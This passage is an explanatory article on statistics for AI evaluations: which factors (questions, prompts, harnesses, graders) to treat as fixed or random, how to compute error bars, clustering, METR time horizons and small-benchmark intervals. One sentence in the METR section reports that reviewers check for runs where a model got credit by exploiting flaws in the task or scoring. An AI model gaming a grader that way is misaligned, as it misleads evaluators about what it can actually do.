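# Which Parts of an AI Evaluation to Hold Fixed and Which to Model as Random

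## What a score depends on, and what fixed and random mean

In an AI evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of tasks, score the results and report a number, often the percentage of tasks solved. Developers use these numbers to compare models and to judge whether a new one is safe to release. The number depends on the model, but also on which tasks the testers picked, how they worded the instructions, what software they put around the model, and who or what marked the results. Anyone who attaches an error bar to the number has to choose which of these factors it accounts for and which it takes as given. Statisticians call the first kind random and the second kind fixed. Both terms have a complicated history, and much of the disagreement about error bars in AI evaluation is about which factors to treat as random and which as fixed.

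### From question to score

Suppose testers are evaluating a language model that works as a coding agent, which means it opens files, runs commands and changes a program over many steps instead of answering once as a chatbot would. The testers have collected 200 software bugs. Each bug is a question, meaning a single test item or task, and a set of questions that testers reuse is called a benchmark. In one of these questions, a calendar program shows the wrong day to users east of Greenwich.

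The testers first write a prompt, which gives the model the fault report and some general instructions. They also choose sampling settings. A language model produces text piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from the likely continuations, and the settings control how far the picks can differ from the most likely one. Under most settings, the same prompt leads to different text on each try.

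The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software between the prompt and the model. It assembles the model's input at every step, passes on its requests to use a tool, keeps or trims the record of earlier steps, and ends the attempt. The tools are programs the model can use, such as a file editor and a command line. They run on machines, and an overloaded machine may cut off a command that would have finished on a faster one. A budget caps the time, money or number of steps the model can use. When the model stops or the budget runs out, a grader turns the result into a score. The grader can be a test suite (automatic checks on the repaired program), an answer key, a person, or another model, usually called a judge. In the calendar case, a judge compares the repaired code with a written standard and returns pass or fail.

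A run is one pass through all this. The evaluation setup is everything except the model: the questions, prompt, sampling settings, harness, tools, machines, budget and grader. If a run on the calendar fault fails, the result alone doesn't show whether the cause was the model or some part of the setup. The model may be unable to handle time zones, the harness may have trimmed the fault report out of the record by step 40, the machine may have timed out during the last check, or the judge may have marked down a correct repair because of its style.

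Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, attributes most of the variability in evaluations to four of these sources: prompts, sampling, disagreement among graders, and the choice of questions. That list suits tests in which a model answers once. An agent's score also depends on the harness, tools, machines and budget.

### The claim settles what is fixed

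Suppose the coding agent scores 70%. Before the testers ask how precise that figure is, they have to choose the number they want it to estimate, called the target quantity. This could be the average share of these 200 faults that the model would repair over endless runs with exactly this setup. It could also be the share it would repair among all faults of this kind, or its average score over every prompt that a sensible user could have written. The 70% can be very close to one of these targets and far from another.

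Testers keep a fixed component at chosen values and state the result for those values only. They treat the values of a random component as draws from a wider population, so the error bar also covers values they did not draw. If they treat the prompt as random instead of fixed, the claim changes from "70% with this prompt" to "about 70% with prompts of this sort" and needs a wider error bar.

*Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a 2024 tutorial by Hermann, Hu and Mozer at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, divides what is held fixed into two kinds. "Fixed factors" are the things an experimenter wants to compare, such as two models. "Constant factors" are things the experimenter wants no conclusion about, such as a harness that both models share, and keeps the same so that they don't muddle the comparison. Random factors are those the experimenter wants to generalise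 over. In the tutorial's example, an experimenter who has compared several algorithms on one architecture expects a certain algorithm to do better on a new data set. This conclusion is conditional on the architecture but covers new data sets, so the data set is a random factor.

### Nouns, verbs and Clark's fallacy

Psychologists ran into the problem decades before anyone tested language models. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells Edmund Coleman's 1964 thought experiment about two experimenters with opposite theories. One believes that people handle nouns better than verbs at some task, such as spelling or typing, and the other believes the reverse. In fact there is no difference. Each experimenter picks a small random set of nouns and a small random set of verbs, recruits participants and finds a statistically significant result that supports his or her own theory.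 Both did the arithmetic correctly, but some words are easier than others, and one experimenter happened to pick easy nouns while the other happened to pick easy verbs. Each would get the same result with new participants if the words stayed the same.

Their mistake is to report a finding about nouns and verbs in general when they only have evidence about a few dozen words. They treat the words as fixed in the analysis but as a sample of the language in the conclusion. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this error the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

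Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same habit in brain-scanning research. They imagine two titles for one paper, the first saying that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Almost any researcher would prefer the second title, but it needs a different analysis. Of 100 randomly chosen brain-scanning experiments, 63 used several stimuli in a way that called for generalising beyond them. They knew of no primary study in the field that had modelled both participants and stimuli as random.

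They also measured how much the shortcut distorts results. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, they compared the ratio of an effect to its uncertainty under the standard analysis and under one that treats stimuli as random. Treating stimuli as random lowered the ratio by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants can therefore make the problem worse, because it shrinks the reported uncertainty without adding new stimuli. The counterpart in AI evaluation is running the same few questions many times.

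### Standard error and coverage

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its target quantity over repeated draws of the random components. It therefore depends on which components the analyst treats as random, because those components change from one imagined repetition of the study to the next. Coleman's experimenters, for example, imagined repeating their studies with new participants but the same words.

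A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Its coverage is how often intervals built the same way contain the target quantity, which should be 95% of the time. *Statistical inferences*, a linguistics text, states that theory guarantees this coverage only when the sample is drawn at random from the population. Coverage also depends on the target. The same interval can have the right coverage for "this model with this prompt" and far too little for "this model with prompts of this sort".

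Ball, Chen and Herley, all at Microsoft Research, showed how large that gap can be. They asked GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, how many times a word such as "mango" appeared in a list made up of two words. A program generated a new list for every trial, with 500 trials for each condition. They varied the length of the list, the pair of words, the share of the list that the target word took up, and the wording of the request. Their first wording put the question before the list and the second put the list before the question. The percentages of correct answers were:

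| List length | Mango/peach, first wording | Airedale/aspidistra, first wording | Mango/peach with mango at 70%, first wording | Mango/peach, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 70.2 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 88.6 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 43.6 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 17.6 | 21.0 |

The textbook margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the share correct and n is the number of trials. For lists of 20 under the first wording, this gives 48.2% plus or minus about 4.4 points. Moving the list in front of the question raised accuracy by 28 points.

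The margin of 4.4 points is right for the narrow claim that GPT-4 is correct about 48% of the time when asked in this way about random lists of mangoes and peaches. Someone who shortens this to "GPT-4 counts the items in a 20-item list correctly 48% of the time" makes the same mistake with the prompt that Coleman's experimenters made with the nouns. For that wider claim, the textbook formula gives only a lower bound on the margin of error, as Ball and colleagues point out.

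GPT-4 is several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The study also compared only two wordings, which is enough to show that wording matters but far too few to estimate how much scores vary across wordings in general. Ball and colleagues suggest generating many rewordings automatically and measuring the spread of the scores.

### Variance components and interactions

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the score. A variance component is the part of the variance in scores that comes from one source, such as questions or graders. When the sources act independently, their components add up to the total variance, so an analyst can estimate each source's share.

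Some variation comes from interactions, where the effect of one component depends on another. In the Microsoft study, researchers tested GPT-4 not only on counting but also on sorting lists of numbers and finding the median, the middle value. In some trials, they attached a person's name to each number. On lists of 21 numbers, adding names lowered sorting accuracy from 88% to 15% but raised median-finding accuracy from 36% to 66%. The average effect of adding names across these two tasks would not describe either one.

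Interactions matter most when testers compare models. A harness that adds five points to every model's score doesn't change the gaps between them, but one that adds ten points to only one model's score can create a gap or reverse it. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a smaller example, a model that has memorised one particular question. An analyst has to record its success on that question as an interaction between the model and the question, because neither the model's general ability nor the question's easiness explains it.

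Splitting the error in a test score by source began in educational and psychological testing. Classical test theory divided a score into a true part and a single error term. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam separated that error by source. Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* traces the approach to an article the three published in 1963. Two years later, Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam extended it to tests in which two aspects of the procedure vary at once, in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*. Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972), now including Harinder Nanda, gave the full treatment in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*.

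Their central idea is the universe score. An examiner who gives a pupil twelve questions and one marker usually wants to know the average score the pupil would get over all the questions and markers that would have been equally acceptable. That average is the universe score, and the set of acceptable observations is the universe. Generalizability theory studies how well the observed score estimates the universe score. Stanford AIMS Lab applies the idea to AI, with models in place of pupils and a variance component for each source of variation, including interactions.

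### Random without a lottery

In these examples, "random" describes the claim the testers want to make, whether or not anyone drew anything by lot. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of Variance*, cites the statistician Frank Yates, who held in 1967 that the logic of the analysis is the same whether an experimenter selected the values at random or chose them on purpose. A published reply to Gelman, *Discussion of "Analysis of Variance"*, gives the example of the fifty US states. Economists looking for a general law tend to treat the states as part of a larger, hypothetical population, although the data include all fifty.

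Statisticians have never agreed on one definition, though. Gelman collected five that were in use and found them incompatible. Applied to a team that has scored its models with three different judges, they run as follows:

1. Fixed effects are the same for every individual and random effects vary. A judge's severity is fixed if it costs every model the same number of points.
2. Effects are fixed if they are interesting in themselves, and random if the interest lies in the population behind them. The judges are fixed if the team wants to know about these three.
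3. A variable is fixed if the sample exhausts the population, and random if the sample is a negligible part of it. The judges are fixed if no others exist.
4. An effect is random if the analyst assumes that it is the realised value of a random variable. This definition makes no mention of any actual population of judges.
5. Fixed effects are those that an analyst estimates by least squares, using each judge's own data. Random effects are those estimated with shrinkage, which pulls each judge's figure towards the average of all the judges.

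The same three judges can be fixed under one definition and random under another. For example, they might be the only judges in existence, while the analyst still estimates their severity with shrinkage. The definition by interest is closest to the usage in which "random" describes a claim. Gelman notes that, oddly, this definition lets an effect switch from fixed to random when the goal changes, even if the data and design stay the same. In his *Rejoinder to "Analysis of Variance"* he went further and wrote that "random effect" has no clear definition.

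Gelman himself proposes dropping "fixed" and "random", calling effects "constant" or "varying" instead, and estimating a variance for every group of varying effects. Suppose doctors have tried the only five known treatments, then learn that these belong to a larger family. On Gelman's account, the estimates for the five stay the same, but the variance across the whole family, until then a by-product, becomes useful. Another of the replies questions whether avoiding the old terms is always wise, because choosing between them requires an analyst to know how the study was designed and to decide how to regard the treatments.

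If a tester can make a component random by deciding to generalise over it, the error bar needs some other justification. A random draw from a complete list would provide one, but no complete list of software faults exists. Testers usually judge instead that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their order or labels would change no probability. Before the first run, a tester who regards the 200 faults as exchangeable would give the same odds on fault 17 as on fault 142. This assumption can fail, for instance if forty of the faults come from one badly written program. One critic of Gelman complained that he treats the effects in a group as exchangeable "without comment", as though there were no alternative.

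### The coding agent's numbers

In the invented coding evaluation, the testers ran the model five times on each of the 200 questions. Of these 1,000 runs, 700 passed, so the score is 70%.

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Each question has its own probability of a pass, p, which the testers would learn exactly if they could run the question forever. The variance of p across questions is 0.15. The variance between runs of the same question is p(1 − p), which averages 0.06 over the 200 questions. The two must add up to 0.21, because a result that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

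One benchmark with these figures has 116 questions the model always solves, 36 it never solves, and 48 it solves half the time. Most of the variation is therefore between questions, and a second run of a question usually gives the same result as the first.

The 0.15 is the variance of the true probabilities, which the testers never see. They see averages of five runs, which vary a little more because each average is partly due to chance. The expected variance of these averages is 0.15 + 0.06/5, or 0.162. Testers who want the variance between questions have to subtract the part that comes from the runs.

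All 1,000 runs used the same prompt and the same judge, so they don't show how much the score would have changed with others. The testers ran side experiments to find out. The model's overall score has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across the prompts they would have accepted, and 4 across the judges they would have accepted. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that prompts and judges shift the score independently.

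The 0.15 and the 0.06 describe single questions and single runs. A score averages over 200 questions and 1,000 runs, so much of their variation cancels out. The 3 points and the 4 points don't average out in this way, because the testers used only one prompt and one judge.

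## Fixing the whole setup

One approach is to fix everything except the model, so that every model gets the same questions, prompt, harness, tools, budget and grader. Only the variation between runs stays random. For the coding agent, this means choosing the narrowest target quantity, which is its success rate on these 200 faults in this setup.

For claims that one system outperforms another under shared conditions, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. It also recommends using either one shared harness or a small set of standard harnesses chosen before testing. It recommends other setups for claims about the most a system can do or how well its safeguards resist attack.

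### Why use a standard test

The main reason to fix the whole setup is that testers can then attribute a difference in scores to the model. If only the model changed between two sets of runs, and the gap is too large to be chance variation between runs, the change of model caused it. Testers can't draw this conclusion when each developer reports a score from its own harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, also warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. The organisation considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models.

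A standard test is also repeatable. A second laboratory that runs the same files should get the same score to within the error bar, and a developer can compare this month's model with last year's.

Fixing the harness also spares testers from having to define a population of harnesses, which they would need to do to treat it as random. Programmers keep writing new harnesses, no complete list exists, and it isn't obvious whether a product with millions of users should count for more than one research group's script. Critics of standard tests have the same difficulty. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran benchmarks under up to 48 configurations each and found that the choice of configuration could reverse comparisons between models, but they declined to define a population of harnesses that those configurations would represent.

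### The error bar when only runs vary

Suppose there are Q questions and K runs of each. Averaging K runs of a question divides its variance between runs by K. Averaging over Q questions, with independent runs, divides the typical question's variance by Q as well. If v is the within-question variance, averaged over the questions, then:

standard error = √(v / (Q × K))

For the coding agent, v is 0.06, Q is 200 and K is 5. The standard error is √(0.06/1,000) ≈ 0.0077, or about 0.8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 68.5% to 71.5%.

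This formula leaves out the variance between questions, 0.15, because every imagined repetition uses the same 200 questions. The textbook formula from Ball and colleagues' counting trials would give √(0.21/1,000), or 1.4 points. That is too large here because the formula treats each of the 1,000 runs as if it had its own freshly drawn question.

Testers have to estimate v. If a model passes a question in r of its K runs, the usual estimate of that question's variance is K/(K − 1) × (r/K)(1 − r/K). Three passes in five runs give 1.25 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.30. This exceeds 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail result can have, but such errors average out over many questions. With one run per question, the formula divides by zero, so testers have no direct way to estimate v.

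Suppose a second model scores 67% under the same setup, with the same v. The variances of the two scores add, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.00006 + 0.00006), or 1.1 points. The 3-point gap is 2.7 standard errors, which is good evidence that the first model does better on these faults in this harness. Twenty runs per question would reduce each model's standard error to 0.4 points, and with enough runs it would approach zero, but the claim would still cover only these 200 faults and this setup.

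### METR's time horizons

OpenAI's example of an appropriately fixed setup is the time-horizon evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success on this curve.

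Each model gets six runs per task, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Reviewers then look for runs where the model got credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. The results resemble the invented benchmark, where most questions add nothing to the run-to-run variance. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

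METR, however, chooses a harness for each model. It first runs the model on a small development set of tasks, where it picks from a handful of candidate harnesses and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the larger test set. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally ran most models in a single harness, about eight times per task, and modified it slightly for two of OpenAI's models. METR now fixes the procedure for choosing a harness more than the harness itself. Keeping the development tasks separate reduces the risk of tuning to the test, but differences between models' scores may be partly due to their harnesses.

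In January, METR (2026) changed the standard and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed large changes to the harness.

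After re-testing, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Comparing GPT-5's new figure with Claude Opus 4's old one, 86 minutes, would have put GPT-5 ahead by a factor of 2.5. With both on the new standard, the factor was 2.1. The estimated doubling time for the leading models' horizon since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance.

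To isolate the effect of the software, METR compared five models on the old tasks under both systems. Their 50% time horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 1.3 times o3's when both models ran under Vivaria and 2.1 times when both ran under Inspect. Sonnet led whichever software was held fixed, but by different amounts. Some of this difference may be chance. When METR compared success rates task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference between the two systems, and both did better under Vivaria. On the enlarged suite, o3's horizons under the two systems were 116 and 119 minutes.

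METR's published error bars also cover more than run-to-run variation. METR computes them by resampling task families, tasks and runs from its data, so it treats the tasks as a sample even though every model attempts the same ones. Under Time Horizon 1.1, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR notes that such intervals overstate the variation between runs, the variation that matters when the same model attempts the same tasks under two systems.

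The method of analysis is also part of the standard. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside reanalysis by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), varied how human completion times enter the calculation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This fits the case for a standard test, since a flaw that affects all models in roughly the same proportion distorts each horizon but largely cancels out when testers compare them.

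A standard also becomes less useful as models improve. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Tasks like this are harder to standardise because another laboratory could copy the test suite but would need different people to score the results.

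### One configuration, three packages

The main objection to this approach is that any standard is one choice among many, and testers may not notice they are making it. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, leaves little to decide beyond the prompt and the sampling settings. Yet Epoch AI looked at four public packages that run it and found four different prompts. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, ranged from 0 to 1. These choices made little difference when Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on an open OpenAI model. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as they varied with a single implementation.

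Li and colleagues found a much larger effect. They ran one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three widely used evaluation packages. They gave each package the same nominal settings: numerical precision, random seed, 300 questions, no worked examples in the prompt and no random sampling. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. One of the packages had no built-in version of BBQ.

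| Package | What it scored on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | How probable the model found the full text of each answer | 46.0% | – |
| HELM-lite | How probable it found each candidate in a format that joins the text together | 61.7% | 91.0% |
| Inspect | How probable it found each of the letters A to D, which stood for the answers | 67.7% | 68.3% |

The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ. Ranking full answers and picking a letter are different tests, because a model that can pick the letter of the true statement may still assign a higher probability to the text of a familiar falsehood. The packages also put different standard wording around the questions. Li and colleagues could not separate these causes without rewriting the packages' code.

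Each package also drew its own 300 questions, so the three sets may have differed, but this is unlikely to explain the gaps. If the packages had drawn their questions at random from the same pool, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be about 4 points on TruthfulQA and 3 on BBQ.

The standard error for fixed questions does not capture this variation. The packages read the model's probabilities directly rather than sampling answers, so repeating a run on the same questions should give the same score. The within-question variance and the error bar are therefore practically zero. A tester could report 46.0%, 61.7% or 67.7% on TruthfulQA, each with a margin of error near zero, and each score would be correct only for the setup that produced it.

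The experiment includes no tests that involve tools. It also covers only one small model, so it can't show whether changing the package would change a ranking.

### Specifying the standard and limiting the claim

Defenders of standard tests can reply that the three packages shared only a short description of a standard, which left out the scoring rule, the exact wording and the list of questions. If Li and colleagues had fixed those too, the scores should have agreed.

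This is a fair reply, but it requires more detail than most testers write down. Li and colleagues concluded that disclosing a configuration is not enough to reproduce a score across packages, partly because some choices are written into the packages' code and users can't change them through the settings. In practice, the standard has to include a stated version of the code and a list of the questions. Testers also have to check that every question ran. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of trouble with the machines.

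OpenAI wants reports to describe the tasks, the model and its settings, the tools, the harness, the budget and the checks for invalid results. They should also state what kind of claim the setup is meant to support. Disclosure alone doesn't stop a developer from picking the standard that favors its own model, so there is good reason to choose the harness before seeing any results.

The conclusion must then be limited to the standard setup. The invented comparison supports the claim that one model repaired 3 points more of these 200 faults than the other, in this harness and with this budget. Even a smaller error bar wouldn't justify saying that the first model is better at repairing software. OpenAI warns that a standard harness can understate what a model can do if the harness lacks a feature the model needs. The test result would still be correct for the shared conditions, but a company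 whose engineers use a different harness may find the order reversed.

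## Treating the questions as a sample

Most people who read a coding score want to know how often the model will repair other faults of the same kind, rather than those particular 200. A second approach therefore treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, but keeps the prompt, harness, tools, budget and grader fixed, as a standard test does.

### Miller's super-population

Miller (2024) brought this view into AI evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, noted that the industry habitually printed the best score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead was more than chance. The paper treats a benchmark's questions as if they were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The evaluation then estimates the model's average score over that population.

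The variance between questions, which the formula for fixed questions left out, now counts as well. With Q questions and K runs of each:

standard error = √((variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / Q)

For the coding agent, the standard error is √((0.15 + 0.06/5)/200), or 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when the questions were fixed. The 95% interval widens from 68.5–71.5% to about 64.4–75.6%, although the data are the same. Testers can get this standard error without knowing the two variances by averaging the runs of each question, computing the variance of the 200 averages, dividing by 200, and taking the square root.

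Extra runs hardly help here. Even unlimited runs of the same 200 faults would leave a standard error of 2.7 points, and getting back to 0.8 points would take 2,700 faults with five runs each. If the testers had used their 1,000 runs on 1,000 different faults, the standard error would have been 1.4 points. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code evaluation, recommends running each problem two or three times in a pilot, checking whether more repetition is worthwhile, and using the rest of the budget for new problems. Repetition helps more when results vary a lot from run to run. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a second run of each question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and unlimited runs cut it by two thirds.

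If testers pool the 1,000 runs of the 200 faults as though each run used a different question, they also get 1.4 points. That is too large for these faults but only half the correct figure for new ones. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a repeated-run code evaluation with the same pattern. Its pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

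### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that each question is a separate draw, but many benchmarks take questions in groups. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage can lose several of them at once. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data of this kind:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

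SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of questions, sᵢ the score on question i, and s̄ the average score. The sum runs over every pair of different questions from the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the adjusted standard error is larger than SE. If a group's questions always have the same result, the group gives only as much information as a single question.

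Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM repeats each math problem in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

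A tester who ignored the passages in DROP would therefore report an error bar a third as wide as it should be.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much the number of groups matters when the number of questions stays the same. The experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into a template and generates many variants from it. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with ten.

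Survey statisticians have a formula for this, the design effect. If each source supplies V questions, and ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between sources, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (V − 1)ρ. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a separate set of questions. With ten variants per template, the factor is 7.66, so the standard error should grow by a factor of √7.66, or about 2.77. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured.

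Clustered methods need a fair number of clusters, however. Resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage with ten templates. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified all come from 12 code repositories. Resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage when 40 tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from a single repository. Qiu's solution is to take ρ from a pilot or from earlier models' published results. On SWE-bench Verified, ρ was much smaller, typically about 0.03, so the choice of repositories did less harm there. Forty tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, against 7.1 for 40 tasks picked at random.

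### Two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, an easy set tends to raise both scores, and the shared increase cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore advises testers to take the difference between the models' scores on each question and compute the standard error of those differences. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance, which is larger when the models tend to miss the same questions.

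Miller uses two fictional models to illustrate the difference this can make. Galleon leads Dreadnought by 2.5 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval, a coding test, and by 2.7 on MGSM. Someone counting wins would choose Dreadnought. The standard errors of the three paired gaps are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points, so only Galleon's lead on MATH clearly exceeds chance.

In the invented coding evaluation, the second model scored 67%, 3 points below the first, and with the questions fixed this gap was 2.7 standard errors. Suppose the two models' success rates on individual faults have a correlation of 0.8. If the testers treat the faults as a sample, the gap has a standard error of 4.1 points in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 2.1 points, which makes the gap 1.4 standard errors. The testers therefore have good evidence that the first model did better on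 these faults, but weak evidence that it would do better on others like them.

Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs. To find a true gap of δ four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, testers need:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the paired difference on one question) / δ²

Detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions in Miller's worked example and about 750 for the two coding models, with each model answering every question five times.

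### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two target quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator but wants it stated. Ye suggests targeting the fixed questions when reporting on a published benchmark or auditing a particular bank of questions, and the population when the questions represent a wider class of tasks.

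Keller and colleagues compared methods of analysis using 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The main method they put forward is a generalized linear mixed model. This is a kind of regression that suits pass-or-fail results and contains both fixed and random effects, which is why statisticians call it mixed. A simple version for a benchmark is:

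log(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. The analyst estimates an ability for each model, treats the question difficulties as draws from a bell curve, and uses the data to help determine the curve's spread. Averaging p over the whole curve, instead of over the questions in the evaluation, gives generalized accuracy.

On GPQA-Diamond, the different methods produced similar estimates but different intervals. Dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. These intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, and repeated runs narrowed them. The mixed model gave even narrower intervals but required further assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve. Some pairs of models, including the two coding models, differed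 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for the chance that this set of questions happened to suit one of the models.

A mixed model also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other on judging whether logical arguments are valid. NIST reports that the table questions differed more from one another than the logic questions did, but that results on any one table question were more consistent. Repeating runs would therefore improve precision more for the logic score than for the table score, which would benefit more from new questions.

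### Thirty out of thirty

All these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many benchmarks are too small for this approximation. Demanding tests are expensive to write. One contract-reading benchmark has 510 documents and cost an estimated $2 million to annotate, and another benchmark contains only 75 machine-learning competitions.

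The formula √(q(1 − q)/n) fails most clearly when a model gets a perfect score. If the model answers 30 questions out of 30 correctly, the formula gives √(1 × 0/30), a standard error of zero. Taken literally, this means the model would never miss a question in the whole population. Resampling the data also gives zero, because every resample is perfect too. Yet a model that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 30 out of 30.

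Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for such cases. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible success rates before the test, and updates it on the results. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, S successes in N questions give the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). For 30 successes out of 30, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. They also recommend the Wilson interval, which needs no prior and runs from 88.6% to 100% for the same result.

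Perfect scores are only the extreme case. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates, and even with 100 questions the usual 95% interval contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. When the questions came in groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size they tried. The main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals, because the true success rates were drawn from the same distributions that those intervals assumed. They therefore repeated the simulations with mismatched distributions, and the Bayesian intervals' coverage was still generally no worse than that of the usual formula.

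### Borrowing from related tasks

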